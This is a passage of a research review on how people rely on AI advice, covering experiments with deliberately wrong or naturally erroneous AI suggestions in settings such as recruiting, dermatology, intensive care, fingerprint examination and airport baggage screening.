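The concept could still be useful because it also applies to correct advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, so a student who copies only correct answers never over-relies but may learn nothing. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the concept this way to explain why students using generative AI retained less mathematics. It argues that calculators and spreadsheets left the reasoning to students, whereas generative AI can take it over. Planted errors alone cannot test this claim because it is about what people can do later without the tool.

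### Learning to distrust a bad assistant

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave every participant wrong answers about half the time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often the assistant was wrong and whether participants found out. They did not pay participants for accuracy, so their experiments also help separate the effect of feedback from the effect of pay.

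Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched.

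| Final conversation | Feedback | Advisor previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, unsure of own answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, unsure of own answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
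| Experiment 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People switched answers less often for an advisor with a bad record if they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference if they didn't. The difference between the first two experiments could have come from testing different students at different times, but Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback and found the same pattern. Its final question was one that each student had answered correctly with high confidence, so every switch was a mistake.

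Feedback did not always protect people completely. In Experiment 1, 61% switched to the answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four. People who are unsure sometimes change their minds anyway, and Jones and colleagues calculated from participants' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so this baseline is an assumption. The final advice was also right for about half of the participants, so switching was not always an error.

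#### Why people did not learn without feedback

The design kept people from judging the advisor by how often it disagreed with their confident answers, which might otherwise have been one of their main clues. Each person's first four questions were two they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, all with equally high confidence. The advisor disagreed with two of the four answers, however accurate it was, so people could tell an advisor that was always right from one that was always wrong only by its arguments.

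The failure to learn without feedback may not apply to people with real expertise, such as an experienced doctor using a poor diagnostic tool, because the tool would keep contradicting things they knew. These participants had little such knowledge. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Experiment 3 also had about 50 people in each conversation group without feedback, so it could not rule out a modest advantage for the advisor with the good record.

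People did notice something was wrong in individual conversations. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the advisor persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Many real tasks provide little feedback on whether advice was correct, or provide it only months later.

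Experiment 3 also tested a one-line hint with no conversation. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but with feedback, their influence also fell when the source had a bad record, from 25% to 6%. People evidently don't need to build a relationship with an assistant to learn how far to trust it.

#### Trust at the start

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human participants as advisors. When people disagreed with the advisor in the first conversation, they switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and people mostly lose it rather than gain it. A good record may still increase trust, since switching to the AI's answer rose from 74% to 90% in an exploratory comparison that better matched the share of true claims.

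The gap between the AI and human advisors does not show that people defer to an advisor because it is a machine. Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, though 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long and used far more mathematics, so the gap may come from better arguments.

#### Distrust without discrimination

Once people know that an advisor is always wrong, they can simply ignore it or do the opposite. Few real tools are wrong every time. When a tool is right half the time, feedback on its past answers can make people more cautious, but they still have to recognise errors in the advice itself to know which new answers to reject.

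How well participants distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice depended on how confident they already were. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mostly because people who were initially right resisted being persuaded otherwise. People usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and when these participants were unsure, they were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one.

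## Recruiters and others given a less accurate tool

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received feedback grew warier of an advisor with a bad record, including on questions it had not yet discussed. Experimenters who lower a tool's overall accuracy are studying this kind of general response. A radiologist who doesn't know that one suggestion is false can react only to that suggestion, whereas someone who knows a tool is right 75% of the time can change how they work on every case, perhaps by looking for longer or ignoring the advice. Experimenters can tell people how accurate a tool is or let them learn it from feedback.

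Comparing a better tool with a worse one therefore combines two effects. The worse tool gives fewer right answers, which directly lowers its users' accuracy. People may also treat its answers differently, which could lower their accuracy further or raise it. If their behaviour stayed the same, a ten-point drop in the tool's accuracy would lower theirs by 3 points when B and H add up to 30. A worse tool can lead to better decisions only if the change in people's behaviour raises their accuracy by more than the tool's extra errors lower it.

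### Four groups of recruiters

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to screen 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

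One group worked without AI. The other groups each had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Software engineers had written the algorithms behind the two imperfect tools for an earlier study, so the tools' errors arose naturally. The 75% tool counts as degraded only because Dell'Acqua had a better one available.

He told each group how accurate its tool was. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes for candidates that were close calls". Those with the 75% tool read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". All recruiters screened four applications alone and eight more with their assigned tool, if they had one. After each application, they learned whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback.

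| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The figures for the three tools add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

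Recruiters with the 75% tool made the right decision 1 percentage point more often than those with the 85% tool, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The case for the weaker tool depends on the score out of 10, which was 0.21 higher with that tool, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

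The score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a five-step scale. A right decision scores from 6 to 10 points, rising with confidence, and a wrong one scores from 5 to 1, falling with confidence. A recruiter who is right three-quarters of the time would therefore gain about half a point on average by making the same decisions with one step more confidence. The difference in correct decisions explains only about a third of the 0.21 gap. The rest could arise if recruiters with the weaker tool were about 0.3 steps more confident, whether they were right or wrong. This extra confidence would be of little use to an employer who only wants to know whom to interview.

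Later accounts present the finding as firmer than it is. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026), from the HBS AI Institute, the Harvard centre where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking". *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in a popular book, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In fact, recruiters with the 85% tool did slightly better than those without AI, though the difference was not significant.

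Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved. But their advantage over the group without AI was 3.3 points on the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 on the last 16, so any learning must have happened earlier, during the practice round.

### Why a better tool might reduce effort

Dell'Acqua explains his result with a model in which a recruiter can either accept what the tool implies about a candidate or put in effort that guarantees the right answer. The recruiter makes the effort only when the chance of being wrong without it outweighs the burden of making it.

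Suppose a recruiter would accept up to a 10-point lower chance of being right to avoid the effort of checking a candidate. If the tool's recommendation is 75% likely to be right, the recruiter checks and is always right. If it is 92% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts it and is right 92% of the time, because checking would be worth only 90 after subtracting 10 points for the effort. The better tool leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter behaves sensibly. The employer, who doesn't have to make the effort, would prefer the recruiter to check.

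In this model, accuracy follows a U-shape as the tool improves. People check everything when the tool is useless, don't need to check when it is perfect, and make mistakes when its quality is somewhere in between. To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, but argues that the same tension between the tool's quality and people's effort would remain if effort only improved their judgment.

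The assumption matters here, though, because recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of applications. Recruiters who spent longer on applications could gain from overruling the 85% tool only if more of the recommendations they rejected were wrong than right.

### Were the recruiters asleep?

The time recruiters spent on each application doesn't fit the model well. The model predicts that people work hardest without a tool and less hard as the tool improves. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 1.4 seconds less per application than those without AI, with a margin of error from about 5 seconds less to 2 seconds more. The group with the perfect tool was no faster. The only clear effect, which the model does not predict, was that the 75% tool slowed recruiters by about 10 seconds compared with having no tool.

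A weak tool seems to have made recruiters work longer. They had to click to open each part of an application, and those with the 75% tool did not click significantly more than the others, so they seem to have spent longer thinking about much the same information. They may have spent the extra time deciding what to do when their own judgment differed from the tool's. There is little sign that a strong tool made recruiters careless.

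Recruiters with the better tools did not follow them blindly either. As Collins points out, people with the 85% tool were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Their accuracy and the rate at which they followed the tool imply that, in every 100 applications, they made about 26 wrong decisions, about 18 by rejecting right recommendations and about 7 by accepting wrong ones. Recruiters with the perfect tool rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although Dell'Acqua had told them it was correct more than 99% of the time. Underestimating the tool clearly led to worse decisions here, although his model implies that it never does.

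Recruiters agreed with the weaker tool, which was 75% accurate, on only 53% of applications. This is puzzling, because two judges who are each right about 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 63%. Perhaps the recruiters deliberately went against the tool, or its accuracy on these applications was lower than 75%, or the measure counts something narrower than agreement. If the 53% figure is right, the recommendations can't have helped much, and the recruiters' small gain over the group without AI would have to come from their extra effort, which would support part of Dell'Acqua's argument.

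He attributes the weaker tool's benefit mainly to experienced recruiters. The tool raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. But only 49 recruiters in the analysis were classed as less experienced, about 12 per group, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

Collins notes that the instructions described the two tools in different tones, as well as giving different accuracy figures, and suspects that people barely distinguish between 75% and 85%. If the tone caused the difference in effort, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously. Giving several groups the same tool with different descriptions would test this.

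### Effort in other experiments

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) also found that a bad assistant can slow people down. Participants looked for information in videos with no AI, a helpful AI or a deceiving one. By the third round, those with the deceiving AI were 1.5% slower than the group without AI on short videos. On long videos they took 24% less time than that group, but saved less time than people with the helpful AI. The paper suggests that some participants grew suspicious and checked the answers, as some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have done.

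*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the best evidence that good advice reduces effort. Participants judged whether statements were true, using GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. The researchers measured effort by how long people took, whether they clicked a link to a Google search and whether they reported using an outside source. People made less effort when GPT-4o's confidence was high, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, but the effect on accuracy was small, and more informative predictions still led to better decisions overall.

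These participants also gave GPT-4o too little weight. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information, since participants gave about the right weight to the AI's predictions taken alone. The recruiters who overruled the 85% accurate tool may have made the same mistake.

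### Physicians with an artificially improved tool

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, raised a tool's accuracy instead of lowering it. They had trained a model that identified the skin disease in 47% of their 364 images. To simulate future systems, they made a second version by replacing many of the model's wrong answers with right ones, which brought its accuracy to 84%.

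The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. Each physician was randomly assigned one version of the model and knew only that it was "not perfectly accurate". They gave up to three possible diagnoses for each image, saw the model's suggestion if it differed from theirs, and could then add it to their list, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it. They learned the correct answer after every image, so they could work out how good the model was.

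| Leading diagnosis correct, eight main diseases | Alone | With the real model | With the improved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | – |
| Primary care physicians | 13% | 22% | about 31% |

The last figure follows from the finding that primary care physicians with the improved model were 4 points more accurate than dermatologists working alone. Across both professions, the improved model raised accuracy by about 8 points more than the real one did.

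Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by only 1.2 points in each profession, which was not statistically significant. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, but they had few correct diagnoses to replace. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the model's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians 14% of the time. Neither figure counts towards H.

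The better tool clearly led to better decisions here. The two versions differed by 37 points, compared with 10 for Dell'Acqua's imperfect tools, so the physicians' effort would have had to fall much more to cancel the gain. The physicians also had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the model's, which left them less opportunity to rely on it instead of working through the case themselves.

#### The same suggestion from a better source

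On 236 of the images, the two versions made exactly the same suggestion. Dermatologists changed their list in response 40% of the time with the real model and 47% with the improved one. For primary care physicians, the figures were 54% and 61%. The difference must therefore come from what physicians had learned about the model on other images. This is much cleaner evidence that reliance depends on accuracy than a comparison of whole sessions, in which the better tool also gives better advice.

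The published figures combine right and wrong suggestions. The researchers altered only wrong answers, so the 236 images must include all of the images the real model got right, about 171, and about 65 it got wrong. Physicians with the improved model may have accepted more of both kinds of suggestion. Separate figures would show whether a good reputation makes a tool's remaining errors more dangerous, and by how much.

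### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

People can also respond to a tool's errors by not using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

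Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at the observed success rate |
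|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, but the drop was much smaller than the success rates would justify. When failures rose from one to five, the value of the chance fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in this stage, so they may have bid low because they doubted their own ability or disliked the effort. Those doubts would also make the tool's record matter less to them.

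Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not significant. The results are still compatible with a gap of about 3 cents, as large as the effect of two additional failures. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. They may have had weaker expectations about what is difficult for AI.

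A bid measures how willing a person is to use a tool, not whether they would accept its wrong answers, since they could pay for it and then check everything it produces. But a person who stops using the tool loses the benefit of its right answers as well as avoiding the harm of its wrong ones.

### Predicting the effect of a different error rate

If people rely on a tool differently when its accuracy changes, experimenters can't assume that B and H measured at one error rate hold at another. Suppose they plant errors in half of a tool's answers and find a B of 20 points and an H of 10, so the tool raises accuracy by 5 points. They want to know how much it would raise accuracy if it were right 90% of the time.

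| Response to the better tool | B | H | Net effect at 90% accuracy | Mistakes caused by wrong advice, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays the same | 20 | 10 | +17 | 10 |
| People accept more advice of every kind | 30 | 15 | +25.5 | 15 |
| People check less and miss more errors | 20 | 30 | +15 | 30 |

The simple projection in the first row could be too low or too high. In the last row, it is off by only 2 points on average accuracy but underestimates threefold the mistakes that wrong advice causes. It would badly mislead a hospital that cares most about rare, serious errors.

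The skin disease experiment allows a rough check with real data. On the eight main diseases, the real model was right about 57% of the time. The researchers corrected its answers on some images to make an improved version, which was right about 83% of the time. The real model raised primary care physicians' accuracy by 9 points. If wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 1.2 points (H), this implies that correct advice raised it by about 17 (B). With the same B and H, the improved model should have raised their accuracy by about 14 points, but it raised it by about 18. Physicians' greater reliance on the improved model probably explains part of the difference. The rest may come from the corrected images, if physicians had more to gain on those.

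The physicians' acceptance of identical suggestions is a better measure of how much their reliance changed. It rose by 7 points, roughly a sixth of its original level for dermatologists and an eighth for primary care physicians, which is a fairly small adjustment for such a large difference in accuracy. But these physicians had analysed only about ten images each, and nobody had told them how accurate the model was. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had been told, followed the 85% accurate tool 21 points more often than the 75% accurate one. People who use a tool at work for months might also adjust more than the physicians did.

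The safest solution is to test the tool at several levels of accuracy, including the one expected in practice. Agarwal and colleagues offer a method that takes less work, for tools that give a confidence level with their advice. They measured how often people were right at each confidence level, then used the results to predict accuracy under five policies, some of which let the AI decide the clearest cases. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the accuracy measured in a second experiment.

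The method assumes that people respond to a stated probability of 90% in the same way however often they see one. This held well enough across the five policies, but all of them used GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, and predicted that the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They did not test that prediction on people, who might check the AI's answers less if nearly all of them came with high confidence.

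## How far planted errors resemble real ones

To apply any of these results to a working tool, we have to assume that people treat an experiment's errors as they would treat the tool's own. Four further studies came closer to ordinary use than most. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, gave doctors made-up treatment advice in a simulated hospital ward. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied an assistant's own mistakes. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, altered the computer-ranked lists that fingerprint examiners used in their normal work. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*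 used wrong answers that a language model had actually given. The table lists these studies with the main earlier cases.

| Experiment | Share of advice wrong | Source of errors | Compared with | Advice shown or optional | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues (flight simulation) | 12% of events | Planted | No aid | Shown | Simulated flight |
| Lyell and colleagues (prescribing) | 50% of vignettes with alerts | Planted | No alerts, correct alerts | Shown | Written cases |
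| Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms) | 30% after the first ten | Planted | Correct suggestions | Shown | No effect on patients |
| Jabbour and colleagues (first trial) | Biased model in 50% of AI vignettes | Bias following a rule | No AI, standard model | Shown | Written cases |
| Qazi and colleagues (first trial) | 50% of vignettes | Planted | Unmodified advice | Optional | Written cases |
| Biro and colleagues (patient messages) | 22% of drafts | Planted or selected | Sound drafts | Shown | Simulated messages |
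| Oh and colleagues (code) | All suggestions for the four flaws | Altered tool | No AI | Optional | Laboratory exercise |
| Shaw and Nave (puzzles) | About 50% | Planted | No AI, right answers | Optional | Small payments in one study |
| Chen and colleagues (tutoring) | 20% | Natural, selected | No AI | Shown | Judgment exercise |
| Dell'Acqua (recruiting) | 0%, 15% or 25% | Natural, weaker tool chosen | No AI, better tools | Shown | Up to $20 for accuracy |
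| Groh and colleagues (skin disease) | 16% or 53% | Natural, some corrected | Own first answer | Shown | No effect on patients |
| Festor and colleagues (intensive care) | 33% | Planted | Own first dose, safe advice | Shown | Mannequin |
| Cusacovich and colleagues (consultations) | 36% | Natural, hard cases chosen | No AI | Shown | Simulated patients |
| Dror and Wertheim (fingerprints) | Match below first place in half of the lists that had one | Planted | Match in other positions | Shown | Believed to be real casework |
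| *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (film questions) | Nearly all | Natural, questions chosen | No AI | Optional in four of five studies | 10 cents won or lost in some groups |

### How often the advice is wrong

In most of the medical experiments, 30% to 50% of the advice was deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* judges the mammogram trial's error rate to be far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the figures it collects mostly support this. One system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist missed about 13% of cases and raised false alarms for about 9% of people who did not have the disease.

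Missed cancers are even rarer in breast screening. In one group of MASAI, a Swedish trial with over 105,000 women, radiologists read mammograms with AI support. Cancer surfaced between screenings in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in that group, and some of those cancers were probably not visible at the screening. This rate describes radiologists and software together, so the software alone may miss more. Even so, the rate is far below that in the recent eye-tracking study, where 14 of the 60 cases were cancers that the tool had missed.

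An experiment in which half of the alerts were wrong would understate how often some deployed tools give false alerts. A sepsis warning system used at hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

A high error rate exaggerates the total harm because it gives people more wrong advice to follow. If each wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time causes nine extra mistakes per 100 cases, and one that is wrong 5% of the time causes 1.5. But each wrong suggestion probably does more harm when errors are rare, because people rely more on a tool that seldom fails. Even if the harm doubled to 60 points at the 5% rate, the total would be three extra mistakes per 100 cases. Experiments with high error rates may therefore understate the harm from each wrong suggestion and overstate the tool's total harm.

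Research on visual search gives another reason to expect this. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a target far more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when 2% of images contain a target rather than 50%, people detect a smaller share of the targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and most attempts to reduce it have failed.

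Adding more targets worked in one study. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that gave feedback, half or all of them containing a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, people improved mainly at finding the one that appeared more often in the added displays. The added displays seem to have helped more by changing how common people believed the target was than by giving feedback.

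Planted errors could have the same effect. A participant who meets several may learn that errors are common and what they look like, and so catch more of them than someone using a tool that makes fewer errors. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments was searching for wrong advice. The effect also depends on participants noticing some of the errors. Several of the mammogram readers who had used R2 ImageChecker before did not realise how often it was now failing, and people who got no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not become warier of an advisor that was always wrong. If people don't notice the errors, their frequency should affect behaviour much less.

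### Where errors fall and how they look

Natural errors tend to fall on hard cases, and the consultation study by Cusacovich and colleagues shows how much this matters. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background where the doctors could not see it, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. The researchers planted no errors.

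The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of these (56.9%). Doctors who never saw the suggestion also gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%), so the 56.9% figure alone is not evidence of severe over-reliance. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8).

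The published counts also allow a rough estimate of benefit and harm for the doctor's first diagnosis:

| Assistant's suggestion | First diagnosis correct without AI | With AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 82% | +18 |
| Wrong | 30% | 12% | −18 |

B and H are about equal, so the break-even accuracy is around 50%. The assistant was right in 64% of assisted consultations, which is why the doctors gained slightly overall. Errors planted at random would have fallen more often on easier cases, where doctors have more correct answers to lose but might also recognise more of the errors. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict.

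Some of the agreement may have come from the consultation itself. The assistant's only input was what the doctor and patient said, so a doctor who pursued the wrong illness and never asked the decisive question could have led the assistant to the same mistake. Vignettes with fixed advice can't reproduce this, because their errors are written in advance. A second opinion from a tool that relies on the doctor's own consultation is therefore less independent than it looks. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

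The kind of error matters as well as its location. Experimenters need errors that are indisputably wrong, so they leave out the debatable mistakes that real models also make. Clear-cut errors should be easier to catch, so the experiments may overstate how well people detect errors in general. But invented errors are not always easier to find, as OpenAI's code-review study showed with its inserted bugs. Keeping only the errors that fooled people in a pilot test would bias the result toward understating detection.

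### Stakes, choice and suspicion

Misdiagnosing a vignette harms no patient, so participants may check AI advice less than they would at work. In the fourth film-question experiment, some participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When AI was available, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for participants with no money at stake, and answered 16% correctly instead of 11%. Participants without AI scored 27% or 28%, whether or not they had money at stake. Low stakes therefore seem to exaggerate reliance somewhat, but the payments removed only a small part of the harm, and they are very different from responsibility for a patient. Blanchard and colleagues point out that none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject of the advice, so it remains unclear whether people check medical claims more carefully than trivial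 ones.

When advice is optional, people can avoid it, as many can at work. In the fifth film-question experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and participants got 7% of questions right without payments and 14% with them. When participants could choose whether to see the answer, the figures were 11% and 16%. Showing the advice automatically may therefore make a wrong answer slightly more harmful, though these were separate experiments with different participants.

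Suspicion has the opposite effect to low stakes, because participants who guess that some advice is false will look for it. Even those who don't guess this know they are being studied, and Dror and Wertheim argue that people who know this don't fully believe the situation they are shown, which weakens its influence on them. A study with vignettes can thus make people both less careful and more suspicious, and nobody can tell from its results alone which effect was stronger.

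### Unsafe doses in an intensive-care simulator

Festor and colleagues tried to make the situation more convincing. They had 38 intensive-care doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, working monitors and a paper chart, and a researcher played a nurse, giving scripted replies. Doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw the AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers invented all six recommendations. The first was always safe, to build trust, but two of the later ones were unsafe, such as a sharp increase in the vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

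Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the AI were about to carry them out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The abstract states that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Asking had no drawback in the simulator, whereas a doctor on a night shift may have to wait for an answer.

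These doctors resisted bad advice much better than participants in most vignette studies, but other features of the experiment are more likely reasons for this than its realistic setting. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the rate at which doctors stopped them. The doctors also chose their own dose first, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. After each recommendation, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop it, which gave them a reason to suspect danger.

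The doses they prescribed are less reassuring. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A larger shift is not surprising, because the unsafe recommendations were much further from what doctors had first chosen. But Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in how far doctors moved as a share of the distance to the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports how far the final doses were from the recommendations for 19 of the same doctors. If the shifts were towards the advice, combining the two sets of averages suggests that doctors moved about a fifth of the way in both cases. For fluids, they moved about a third of the way towards safe advice and a fifth towards unsafe advice. Doctors can evidently refuse a dangerous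 dose and still move towards it, so a study that only asks whether they accepted the advice would miss this effect.

The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked paused their gaze on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Doctors looked only a little more at the four kinds of explanation on the screen when the advice was unsafe, though Nagendran and colleagues had too few doctors to rule out a real difference. They also didn't look back significantly more at the chart or the monitors. They seem to have recognised the dose as implausible from what they already knew. That works for a dose far outside normal practice, but it would do little to catch a subtle error that doctors could find only by checking the chart.

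The simulator also let the researchers test pressure from a colleague, which vignettes rarely include. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, dropped their objections and accepted the advice.

### Altered lists in real fingerprint work

Dror and Wertheim removed suspicion altogether by not telling participants that the advice had been altered. Police laboratories use automated fingerprint identification systems to search a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene. The system returns a ranked list, and a human examiner decides whether any print on it matches. The researchers sent altered lists to 23 qualified examiners through the software the examiners used for everyday casework.

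Each examiner received a list of 10 or 20 prints for each of 160 marks and had to compare every print on the list. The researchers left the true match out of some lists and placed it at or near the top or bottom of others. The advice was the ranking, which was wrong whenever the match was not in first place. Because different examiners saw the same match in different positions, the researchers could separate the effect of the ranking from the difficulty of the print.

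Examiners missed 26.2% of the matches at the top of the list and 28.6% of those lower down (the second figure is calculated from the published percentages). Chance could easily explain this difference. Examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was at the top. When they compared prints quickly, though, they were more likely to miss a match if it was lower on the list.

Examiners also declared 49 false matches in 55,200 comparisons, mostly with prints in the first two places on the list. Dror and Wertheim suspect that many were slips in using the software, and only 12 remained after they removed the doubtful ones. They interpret false matches near the top of a list that also held the true match as a sign that the ranking biased examiners. Similarity could also explain these errors. The researchers inserted the true match into a list the system had already ranked, so the other prints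 near the top were probably those that most resembled the mark.

The small overall effect suggests that large effects in laboratory experiments may not carry over to routine work, although a position on a list is much weaker advice than a named diagnosis, and these examiners could not skip any of the prints. According to the report, most lists needed to lack a match, as in real casework, but almost exactly half of them (1,832 of 3,680) contained one. If matches are easier to miss when they are rare, examiners might miss more of them in ordinary work. The database also held prints from only about 3,000 people, whereas real ones hold tens of millions and return more convincing false matches.

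### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports routinely use a version of this method. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' real bags, and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was fictional. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It gives screeners practice at spotting threats they almost never see and shows managers which screeners miss too many. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

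The inserted images raise the same question of realism, although they are planted threats rather than wrong advice. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of them. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws could score well without being equally good at finding real weapons.

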